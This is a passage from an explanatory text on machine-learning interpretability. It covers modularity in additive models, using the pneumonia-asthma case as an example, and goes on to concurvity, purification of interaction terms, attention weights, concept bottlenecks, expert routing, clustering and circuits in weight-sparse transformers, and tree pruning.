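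Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, sets a stricter standard for policies that decide which customers receive a promotion. The whole policy has to fit into one short sentence, and Zhang cites research suggesting that people generally can't understand sentences with more than five clauses. Zhang compares typical interpretable models to a dictionary in which customers have to look up their own case. In data from a retailer's $10 promotion, the best three-clause policy earned 7.5% less profit than the best black box.

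No single depth separates readable trees from unreadable ones, because readers have different tasks and trees of the same depth can differ greatly in size. A full tree of depth six has 64 leaves, but a lopsided one can have as few as seven.

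## Modularity: interpreting one part on its own

A person who can't follow a whole model may still be able to interpret a meaningful part of its prediction process independently of the rest. Murdoch and colleagues call a model modular when this is possible, and add that models are modular to different degrees.

Requiring the portion to be meaningful rules out many parts that are easy to describe. For example, knowing that a weight in a neural network multiplies its input by 0.37 rarely answers a question that someone has about the model. A curve that shows how predicted risk changes with age is meaningful because it answers such a question.

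The interpretation of a part must also be independent, meaning that it stays true whatever the rest of the model contains. Suppose a reader concludes from one part that the model raises the predicted risk when blood pressure is high. If the model does this only for patients under sixty, the conclusion is wrong for everyone else, and the reader has to look at more of the model to find that out.

Lipton's decomposability is stricter than modularity because it requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. For example, a model might add a plotted curve for age to the output of an opaque network that handles all the other features. This model is modular because a reader can interpret the age curve alone, but it isn't decomposable. Anonymous or heavily engineered inputs also prevent a model from being decomposable, but they undermine modularity only for the parts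 that use them.

Lipton doesn't explicitly ask for independence, though. One of his examples is a node in a decision tree that stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A reader can fully understand this description, but the node's effect on a prediction depends on where it sits in the tree.

### Reading one term of an additive model

Generalized additive models (GAMs) are the usual example of modularity. If a GAM has no terms for pairs of features, changing one feature changes the sum by the same amount whatever the values of the others. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, explains that this is why people can plot and study each feature's function separately.

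Suppose an invented GAM predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. For one patient, it adds up these terms:

| Term | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 |
| Age | +1.1 |
| Blood pressure | +0.4 |
| Asthma | −0.5 |
| Total | −2.0 |

The model converts a total score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of −2.0 means a 12% risk of death. Without the asthma term, the score would be −1.5 and the risk 18%.

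If the asthma term is zero for patients without asthma, someone who sees only this term can tell that asthma lowers the score by 0.5 for every patient who has it, which multiplies their odds of dying by about 0.61. The rest of the model can't change this effect. They can also tell that deleting the term wouldn't change the prediction for any patient without asthma.

The asthma term alone doesn't show how many percentage points asthma takes off the predicted risk, because that depends on the patient's other terms. For this patient, it takes off six points. If the other terms add up to zero, asthma lowers the risk from 50% to 38%, and if they add up to −4, from 1.8% to 1.1%. The term also doesn't show whether a patient is at high risk overall, or whether asthma really protects anyone.

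### The pneumonia model

The asthma term comes from a real case. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

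Their concern came from a less accurate rule-based system, which had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where effective treatment brought their death rate below the average. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without that treatment.

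The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma feature. They worried more that the networks might contain similar patterns nobody had thought to look for, such as one involving pregnant women, who might also have received unusually intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that they could easily change.

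Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which recorded 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The researchers trained a GAM with 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. An expert could repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raised the risk.

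Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more intensive care. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern. The graph for heart rate showed almost no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute. No patient had a recorded heart rate in this range, apparently because the hospitals had entered normal rates as zero. A doctor could spot each of these problems by looking at one graph, without working out any patient's risk.

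Deleting the asthma term only partly repairs the model, however. The model then predicts the same risk for patients with asthma as for otherwise similar patients, although patients with asthma would be at higher risk without intensive care. Most of them received that care, so the size of the difference can't be estimated from the data and an expert has to choose it. Terms for related features, such as wheezing, may also include some of the effect of intensive care, and deleting the asthma term would leave them unchanged.

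Caruana and colleagues compared the accuracy of several models on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
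| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On these two tasks, choosing a modular model reduced predictive performance very little. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but the networks from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the GAM with pairs.

### When features interact

A GAM without pair terms can't represent interactions, and *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) warns that this can make it less accurate than more complicated models. The usual remedy is to add terms for some pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps. In Caruana and colleagues' two tasks, adding them raised the AUC by only 0.003 to 0.004.

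Pair terms make the single-feature curves harder to interpret, because a feature's own curve no longer describes its whole effect. In the pneumonia model, the pair term for age and cancer showed the highest risk for the youngest patients with cancer and a lower risk for older ones. Among patients without cancer, risk rose with age. To see how age affects a patient's prediction, a reader has to combine the age curve with every heat map that includes age. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs, so a designer who wants readable curves has to leave out most of the pairs.

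A feature's curve shows only part of its effect when a pair term also uses that feature. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes a model with two features and a pair term. It interprets a falling curve for the second feature as meaning that higher values make the outcome less likely if the other feature stays the same. This may not hold, because the pair term also changes with the second feature and could outweigh the curve. In the paper's example, the curve contributes 0.13 and the pair term 0.25.

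Pair terms that share a feature can even cancel out. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, give an example with three yes-or-no features, where the model predicts "yes" if the total is zero or more. With x₁ and x₃ both fixed at 1, the terms are:

| x₂ | Term for x₁ and x₂ | Term for x₂ and x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

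Each term changes by five points when x₂ changes, so someone who read only one term would think x₂ was very important, even though it makes no difference in this case.

Refaeli and colleagues study how hard it is to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a neural additive model's prediction. These models are GAMs whose curves are small neural networks. Without interactions, the number of checks needed grows only in proportion to the number of features, although each check can be slow. Once terms can combine even a small, fixed number of features, the problem becomes as hard as it is for neural networks in general.

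They offer two ways around this. One is to allow only a few interactions, with little overlap between them. The other is to analyse each term separately, as if a shared feature could have different values in different terms. The second method's reasons are always sufficient, but they can include features that aren't needed. In the example, this method would treat x₂ as necessary, because it would add the two worst values and get −4.

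### When features move together

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, have the same value in every case, and the outcome equals that value. A model can predict the outcome perfectly as x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/2 or 2x₁ − x₂, but x₂ has no effect in the first formula and a negative effect in the last.

In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) call this problem concurvity. It arises when the outputs of a GAM's curves are strongly correlated, so the curves can trade off against each other or cancel. The researchers trained neural additive models on artificial data in which only the first of two features determined the outcome. When the two features were identical, the models spread the effect over both.

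Concurvity can occur even when the features have no linear correlation. In another experiment, the first feature was drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the second was its absolute value. The outcome equalled the second feature. A model could use the second feature directly or calculate its value from the first. The outputs of the two trained curves had a correlation of 0.92.

Real features are rarely identical, but related ones can still change what a reader sees. In Lipton's example, vaccination could seem to raise or lower the risk of flu in a linear model, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Caruana and colleagues warn that some of their graphs would change if they retrained the model with other features added or removed. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem in boosted trees,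 where the choice between correlated features is effectively arbitrary. Changing the random seed can swap their importance rankings while barely changing accuracy.

Räz treats this kind of sensitivity as a problem for people who want to learn about the world from a model, not for those who only want to understand the model. This view has some merit, since in the version 2x₁ − x₂, raising x₁ alone by one does raise the prediction by two. But if x₁ and x₂ always move together, x₁ never rises alone in practice. Someone who reads only the curve for x₁ will expect predictions to vary twice as much as they do, and so will misunderstand how the model behaves on real cases.

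Siems and colleagues add a penalty during training for correlation between the outputs of different curves. In the experiment with a number and its size, the penalty reduced the correlation from 0.92 to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy. When two features were identical, a moderate penalty removed the concurvity, and only a very strong one increased the model's errors. With the concurvity removed, the model relied on just one of the two features, and chance determined which. When the correlation between the features was 0.9, the model was more likely to rely on the one that determined the outcome. The penalty therefore makes the curves easier to read, but it can't guarantee that the model uses the right feature.

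A reader can also treat related features as one part of the model. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) proposes measuring the importance of features as a group. This suits the example of x₁ and x₂ because their combined contribution is the same in every version, even though their separate contributions differ.

### When an effect can move between terms

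Even when the features are unrelated, a model's terms can be changed without changing its predictions. In the invented pneumonia model, one could subtract 1 from every value of the age curve and add 1 to the baseline, and every prediction would stay the same. The example patient's age term would fall from +1.1 to +0.1, and age would seem to matter much less for her.

Caruana and colleagues remove this freedom by shifting each term so that its average over the training patients is zero. A positive value then means a higher risk than average for that term. For example, if a tenth of the patients have asthma, the asthma term becomes −0.45 for those who have it and +0.05 for everyone else, while the baseline falls by 0.05. They say this makes the model more modular, because one can delete a term without raising or lowering predictions overall.

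Pair terms create a bigger problem, because an effect can move between them and the single-feature terms. Take the product x₁·x₂, where both features are yes-or-no. It equals 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Here are three ways to write it as a sum:

| x₁ | x₂ | Pair term only | x₁ + x₂ + pair term | Constant + x₁ + x₂ + pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0 |
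| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 |

The versions make identical predictions, but to a reader who looks only at the term for x₁, the feature seems to have no effect in the version with only a pair term, to add a full point in the next, and to make a difference of half a point in the last.

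In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) propose always using the version that leaves as little as possible in the pair term. Their algorithm moves the average of each row and column in the pair term's table into the single-feature terms, then moves the averages of those terms into the constant. When all combinations are equally common, this turns the version with only a pair term into the version in the last column.

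This procedure, which the researchers call purification, doesn't change any predictions, so accuracy stays the same. It needs only one pass when all combinations are equally common, and they prove that it converges quickly otherwise.

Purification can greatly change what people see. In a model of Californian house prices, the original pair term for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This result disappeared after purification.

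Many GAMs fit the single-feature terms before the pairs, as Caruana and colleagues did, which reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. When Lengerich and colleagues purified such a model for intensive-care patients, the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, changed considerably, though the curve for age barely did.

The result of purification also depends on how common each combination of feature values is. If x₁ and x₂ are each present in half of all cases, independently, then purifying x₁·x₂ gives x₁ an individual effect of 0.5. If each is present in only a tenth of cases, that effect is 0.1, because x₁ changes the product only when x₂ is present. When Lengerich and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, changing the assumed distribution altered the strength of many effects. The paper is inconsistent about whether it also altered their direction. An auditor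 who quotes the effect of one feature therefore needs to say which population it refers to.

### Conditional independence

Probabilistic models can be modular too. Murdoch and colleagues note that a designer can specify which variables are independent of each other once another variable is known, and that this makes it easier to think about the parts separately.

Suppose an invented model estimates whether a patient has flu. It assumes that fever and cough are unrelated among people with flu, and also among people without it. The model then needs only three facts:

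- 10% of patients have flu.
- Fever occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 10% of the others.
- Cough occurs in 70% of patients with flu and 20% of the others.

A doctor can check the figures for fever without knowing those for cough, and can replace them if a new strain of flu causes fever less often. To make a prediction, the model multiplies the odds of flu by 8 for a fever and by 3.5 for a cough, which raises them from 1:9 to about 3:1, a probability of 76%.

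The parts are separate only because the designer treated them as independent, an assumption that may be false. If the records list "fever" and "high temperature" as two symptoms, the model counts the same evidence twice, and the probability of flu rises from 47% to 88%. Each set of figures is correct on its own, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the mistake.

### Is a decision tree modular?

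Upadhya and Cohen describe decision trees as both modular and simulatable. Whether the trees are modular depends on which part someone wants to interpret.

A leaf is easy to interpret if the reader has its whole path. In the loan tree, anyone who has missed a payment and has savings of 5,000 or less gets a prediction of default. This stays true whatever happens in the other branches, so an expert could check or change the prediction at this leaf without affecting anyone else.

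A subtree, by contrast, applies only to the cases that reach it. The loan tree's savings test doesn't apply to applicants who have never missed a payment. Räz makes the more general point that people can't infer how a tree behaves in one region from how it behaves in another. He argues that people therefore understand a tree from the top down, by first seeing how it divides up all the cases. They can understand a linear model from the bottom up, because each feature has the same effect everywhere.

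Rule lists have a similar weakness, since a later rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed.

Trees and GAMs also make different questions easy, because a tree divides naturally into groups of cases and a GAM into features. Upadhya and Cohen point out that a reader can explain one of a tree's predictions from a single path, but needs all of a GAM's terms to explain one of its predictions. To find the effect of one feature, a reader needs only one curve in a GAM without pairwise terms, but may have to search a whole tree.

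This makes the GAM easier for an expert to repair than a tree. If a tree had learned the asthma pattern, an expert would have to find every test for asthma. To delete a test, the expert would also have to decide which branch to keep, because the branches may contain different tests further down. In the GAM, the expert only has to delete the asthma term and any pair terms that include asthma.

### Models with one property, both or neither

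Simulatability and modularity can occur separately, as four examples show:

| Model | Can a person follow the whole model? | Can a person interpret one feature alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Points score with five features | Yes | Yes |
| GAM with 200 features and no pairs | No | Yes |
| Small tree for "exactly one of two features" | Yes | No |
| Dense neural network | No | No |

The CHADS₂ stroke score has both properties, since it is short and each condition always adds the same number of points.

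In a GAM with 200 features, each curve is as easy to interpret as it would be in a GAM with five. But to work out one prediction, a person has to read 200 values and add them up, and nobody could keep all the curves in mind.

Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting returns to hospital is a much larger example, with 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. Looking at each term's graph for ten seconds would take more than 12 hours. The researchers instead sort the terms by how much they raise a particular patient's risk, and say that fewer than 100 are usually relevant to each patient. They show the top six for a patient who had often been in hospital recently and had a 93% predicted chance of returning. Those six terms add about 1.5 to the patient's score, but getting from the average risk to 93% takes an increase of about 5, so the doctor sees less than a third of the reason for the prediction.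 Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms can't fully explain a prediction, which makes their claim that people can fully understand the model's predictions hard to accept.

The small tree predicts "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. It has only three tests and four leaves, so a person can understand the whole tree at a glance. But they can't interpret one feature without knowing the other, because adding a feature changes the prediction from "no" to "yes" when the other is absent and from "yes" to "no" when the other is present. If all four combinations are equally common, the single-feature terms in a purified additive version are zero, and the pair term contains the whole effect. Someone interested in groups of cases could still interpret each leaf separately, and might reasonably call the tree modular in that sense.

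A large dense neural network's computation has too many steps for a person to follow. Each unit also passes its output to every unit in the next layer, so the effect of any one weight depends on many others.

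## Modularity in neural networks

A person can't read the parts of a dense neural network one at a time, but designers can build in parts meant to be readable, and training sometimes produces others. Murdoch and colleagues cite attention and modular architectures as examples of built-in parts and say both give limited insight into how a network works.

### What attention weights leave out

Attention is a step that controls how much information a network takes from each position in its input. Given a sentence, the network calculates a weight for each word, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies each word's value, a set of numbers representing the word, by that word's weight and adds up the results. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, repeat this step many times. The weights are easy to display over the text, so people often read them as showing which words mattered.

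However, the weights alone don't determine the result. A word with a large weight can contribute very little if its value is close to zero. Different weights can also give the same result. If three words have the values 1, 2 and 3, putting all the weight on the second gives 2, and so does splitting it equally between the first and the third. In later layers, the value at one word's position includes information from other words, so a large weight on "film" may bring in information about "dull".

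Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that they could often replace a trained network's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that changing the weights for one case at a time, with the rest of the network fixed, doesn't produce a model that training would have reached. When they trained whole models to use different weights, those weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what people expect from an explanation.

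Their reply shows that attention weights contain real information, but not that a person can read the reasons for a prediction from them. A weight correctly describes one step, but to know what that step contributed, the reader also needs to know the values and what later layers did with the result.

### Concepts, modules and experts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) used this design to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs. If the second stage is a small linear model, a doctor can read it without knowing how the first stage processes the image. The doctor can also correct a predicted concept and see how the grade changes.

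This works only if each concept's value represents just the concept it is named for. The value is usually a number between 0 and 1, and training for accurate grades can lead the first stage to encode extra information in it. The first stage might output 0.9 for bone spurs when a knee has also lost cartilage, and 0.7 when it hasn't. A doctor would read both values as "bone spurs present", but the second stage could use the difference to give the first knee a worse grade. If the doctor confirmed the bone spurs by setting both values to 1, the second knee's grade would get worse, even though the doctor had only agreed with the model.

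Researchers call this problem leakage. Passing on only "yes" or "no" for each concept leaves less room for it, but can lower accuracy if the list of concepts omits something important. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found that learned concepts contained extra information and that the natural remedies did not fully work.

Designers can also build a network from modules with different tasks. The neural module networks that Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016 answer questions about pictures, and each question determines how the modules fit together. For "What colour is the dog?", one module finds the dog and another names the colour at that location. New combinations of the same modules can answer other questions, so a reader might hope to study each module only once.

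A module's name describes what its designer wanted it to do, which may not be what it learns to do. If training rewards only the final answer, a module for finding dogs might also mark the dog's surroundings because they help the next module guess the dog's colour. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) found that the intermediate outputs of such modules differed from what their designers expected.

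A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router, or gate, that sends each input to a few of them. In a language model, the router usually chooses experts separately for each token (a word or part of a word) in every layer that has experts. *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* argues that such designs should be easier to interpret, because the gate can learn an insightful way to divide the problem and each module can learn a simpler function. It also points out that research on modular networks had concentrated on their performance.

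A division of work among experts that helps a model perform well may not be one that people recognise. Training often includes a penalty for using some experts much more than others, which can spread one subject over several experts. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang and colleagues examined how a language model with eight experts per layer routed different kinds of text. They found no obvious division by topic, though some routing patterns were related to syntax.

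Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, describe two designs meant to give experts clearer roles. Gradient routing fixes in advance which task each expert will learn, so that a user can later remove one ability. MONET trains experts to specialise in different types of input without anyone assigning the types. Switching off an expert can show that an ability depends on it, but not how the expert works. MONET has 262,144 experts in each layer, far more than a person could inspect.

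### Looking for parts in ordinary networks

Even without a modular design, training might divide a network into groups of neurons that mostly work among themselves. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such groups in the weights. They treated the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection and used an algorithm to divide the neurons into 12 clusters. They then added up one fraction for each cluster:

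(strength of the connections that leave the cluster) / (total strength of its neurons' connections)

The total, called the n-cut, is 0 if the clusters are completely separate. With 12 clusters of similar size, it is about 11 if the connections ignore the clusters. Networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, and most scored lower afterwards.

A few large weights can create clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, were often more clusterable than all 50 shuffled copies. Large image classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Training therefore creates some structure, but the clusters are far from separate. *Pruned Neural Networks are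 Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper with the same approach, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of small images placed side by side. Some networks saw two images of the same class and had to name the class. Others saw two images from random classes and had to add the class numbers and give the last digit, a task where processing each half separately would help. The networks trained to add were more clusterable than the others relative to their own shuffled versions, but not in absolute terms.

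Weights alone can't show what a cluster does, so in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started from a function and looked for the weights responsible for it. They froze a trained network and trained a mask that kept or removed each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights the task didn't need.

In one experiment, a network had to calculate two sums, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each. The sums had separate inputs and outputs. With only the weights that the mask had kept for the first sum, a simple feedforward network got that sum right every time, but the second only 1% of the time, no better than guessing. Removing only those weights reduced accuracy to 20% on the first sum, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%.

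The network had therefore learned addition twice, in two nearly separate places. This helps independence, since changing one part would barely affect the other, but someone who worked out how the first part adds numbers would have to start again with the second. When a network used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to use different weights for different functions, but fail to reuse weights when the same function is needed twice.

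They also found weights in image classifiers that mattered for only one class, and removing them sharply reduced accuracy on that class. In all these experiments, researchers located a function by intervening on the network, without working out how the network carried it out.

### Training for separate clusters

If ordinary training leaves clusters entangled, one can add a reward for separating them. Golechha and colleagues measure separation by the share of a layer's squared weights that connect neurons in the same cluster:

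C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

When the researchers divided an ordinary image classifier into two clusters, C was about 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected from a random division. They then trained new models to predict well and keep C high. They assigned neurons to clusters arbitrarily at the start, so that each cluster's function would develop during training.

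A one-layer transformer trained this way learned modular addition, a simple task, perfectly even with its clusters completely separate. Golechha and colleagues also trained a classifier with four clusters to recognise ten kinds of images. They tested each cluster by running the network with only that cluster switched on, and with only that cluster switched off. One cluster was enough to recognise deer, and the network could not recognise them without it. The same was true of another cluster for trucks.

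They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. With four clusters, the model needed only one or two for most of the correct predictions they examined. A model fine-tuned without the reward needed three or four for a large fraction of those predictions. When the researchers trained individual layers until performance began to suffer, the clusters in many layers were still connected. In the run that covered all the layers, they separated only the weights leading into each layer's feedforward part, so the clusters could still exchange information elsewhere.

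These tests show which clusters the model needs for a prediction, but nobody worked out what a cluster computes. Golechha and colleagues noticed that the cluster for ships also helped with aeroplanes and birds. They suggested this was because all three have a pointed front, but did not test the idea. If the cluster responds to blue backgrounds instead, a reader who accepted their suggestion would be wrong about which mistakes the model makes.

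Other researchers encourage clusters by penalising distance. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a method by Liu and colleagues that places neurons at points in space and penalises long connections, so that neurons that work together tend to end up close together. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies the idea to models that learn by trial and error, and adds methods for finding the resulting modules and identifying what they do.

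### Small circuits in sparse networks

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of a transformer's connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, an algorithm searched for a small circuit, a set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

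Three of these circuits are the clearest examples here of people reading part of a network. The researchers chose them because they looked simple and spent about a day on each. One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works like this:

1. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
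2. An attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark.
3. The same step copies the value of the second unit to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The attention weights would show only where the model copied from. The reader also needs the second unit to know what it copied.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would lower the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism, because they used it to predict errors on new inputs without running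 the circuit by itself.

Gao and colleagues also checked the circuits for all the tasks by intervening on the models. When they froze everything else, the circuits still worked, and when they disabled only the circuits, the models did much worse.

It is less clear whether an interpretation of a circuit holds outside the task. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 could matter on other tasks. The researchers looked at the model's activity across its training data and found that some units had the same meaning everywhere but others did not. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

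### Whether the circuits belong to the model

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on short stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked readable. But Drori found that the search could produce circuits that didn't describe what the complete model was doing.

One test used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo ran", the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Searching through many possible subsets can therefore create an ability that the model doesn't use. The same caution applies to the masks of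 Csordás and colleagues.

In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people mentioned in a sentence. The sentences used to search for circuits always had one male and one female person, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender, and the complete model got 81% of such sentences right. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original sentences. Many of them almost always failed on the same-gender sentences, so they had missed the method the model used.

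Individual units could also change their meaning. One unit separated questions from statements in the reduced model but not in the complete one, so a description of it based on the circuit would have been convincing but false.

Drori attributes the problem to the search rather than to sparse training. Drori's experiments also set unused units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages, which Drori says may give more faithful circuits. This criticism applies less to the bracket circuit, because a prediction based on it held for the complete model. A commenter on Drori's post suggests testing other circuits more strictly by switching off random or deliberately difficult selections of the unused units, so that the result can't depend on the search finding removals whose errors happen to cancel.

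### Reading one weight at a time

Finding a circuit requires choosing a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead asked whether a single weight has a clear role across all the kinds of text a model was trained on. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. For one weight in the Python model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

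They tested each rule by switching the weight back on only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this restored at least 75% of the lost performance, and if switching the weight on everywhere else restored at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would explain nothing. These are the shares of nonzero weights with a rule that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
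|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

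The advantage of sparse models seems real, although even in the best one, most of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation, but their count includes the zero weights. A zero weight means only that a connection is missing, which explains little about how the model makes predictions.

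This method covers more of the network than the circuits that Gao and colleagues read, but it explains less about each part. A language model wrote the descriptions, which were tested with interventions, so nobody had to read the weights. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and each of its nine nonzero input weights has its own rule, some for single digits and others for two- or three-digit numbers. The rules don't explain what the model then does with a three-digit number.

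### The cost of sparse models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones. More capable models might also do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, even with sparse weights.

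They therefore tried using a sparse model to interpret an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activity. In one test, the dense model processed text that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's unit for the type of mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

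In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues avoid this training by tracing circuits through the neurons of ordinary language models. Researchers often trace circuits with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activity as features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora and colleagues report that the model's own neurons are just as sparse a set of features. This could make circuits in ordinary models easier to find, but to understand a short list of active neurons, a person must also be able to say what each one does.

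## Keeping trees readable by shrinking or dividing them

A designer can keep a decision tree readable by shrinking it or by dividing it into several small trees. If the tree is small enough, a person can follow the whole model. Dividing a tree relies more on modularity, because the reader can study the parts one at a time.

### Setting a price on leaves

A common way to shrink a tree is to choose the version with the lowest value of

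error rate + λ × number of leaves

The designer sets λ, which works as the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than one training case in a hundred. These are the scores for the loan tree and for smaller versions of it:

| Tests in the tree | Leaves | Errors out of 100 | Score, λ = 0.01 | Score, λ = 0.02 | Score, λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
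| Missed payments, savings and debt | 4 | 18 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Missed payments and savings | 3 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Missed payments and debt | 3 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Missed payments only | 2 | 22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| None | 1 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The full tree is best when λ is 0.01, and the root test alone is best when λ is 0.03. The savings test and the debt test each correct the predictions for two applicants, so neither justifies an extra leaf when λ is above 0.02. The root test corrects 18 predictions, so it is worth keeping until λ reaches 0.18.

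Pruning applies this idea to a tree that a greedy algorithm has already grown. It replaces a branch with a single leaf whenever the benefit of having fewer leaves outweighs the extra errors. Growing the tree first is safer than stopping at the first unhelpful test, because some tests help only when combined with a later one.

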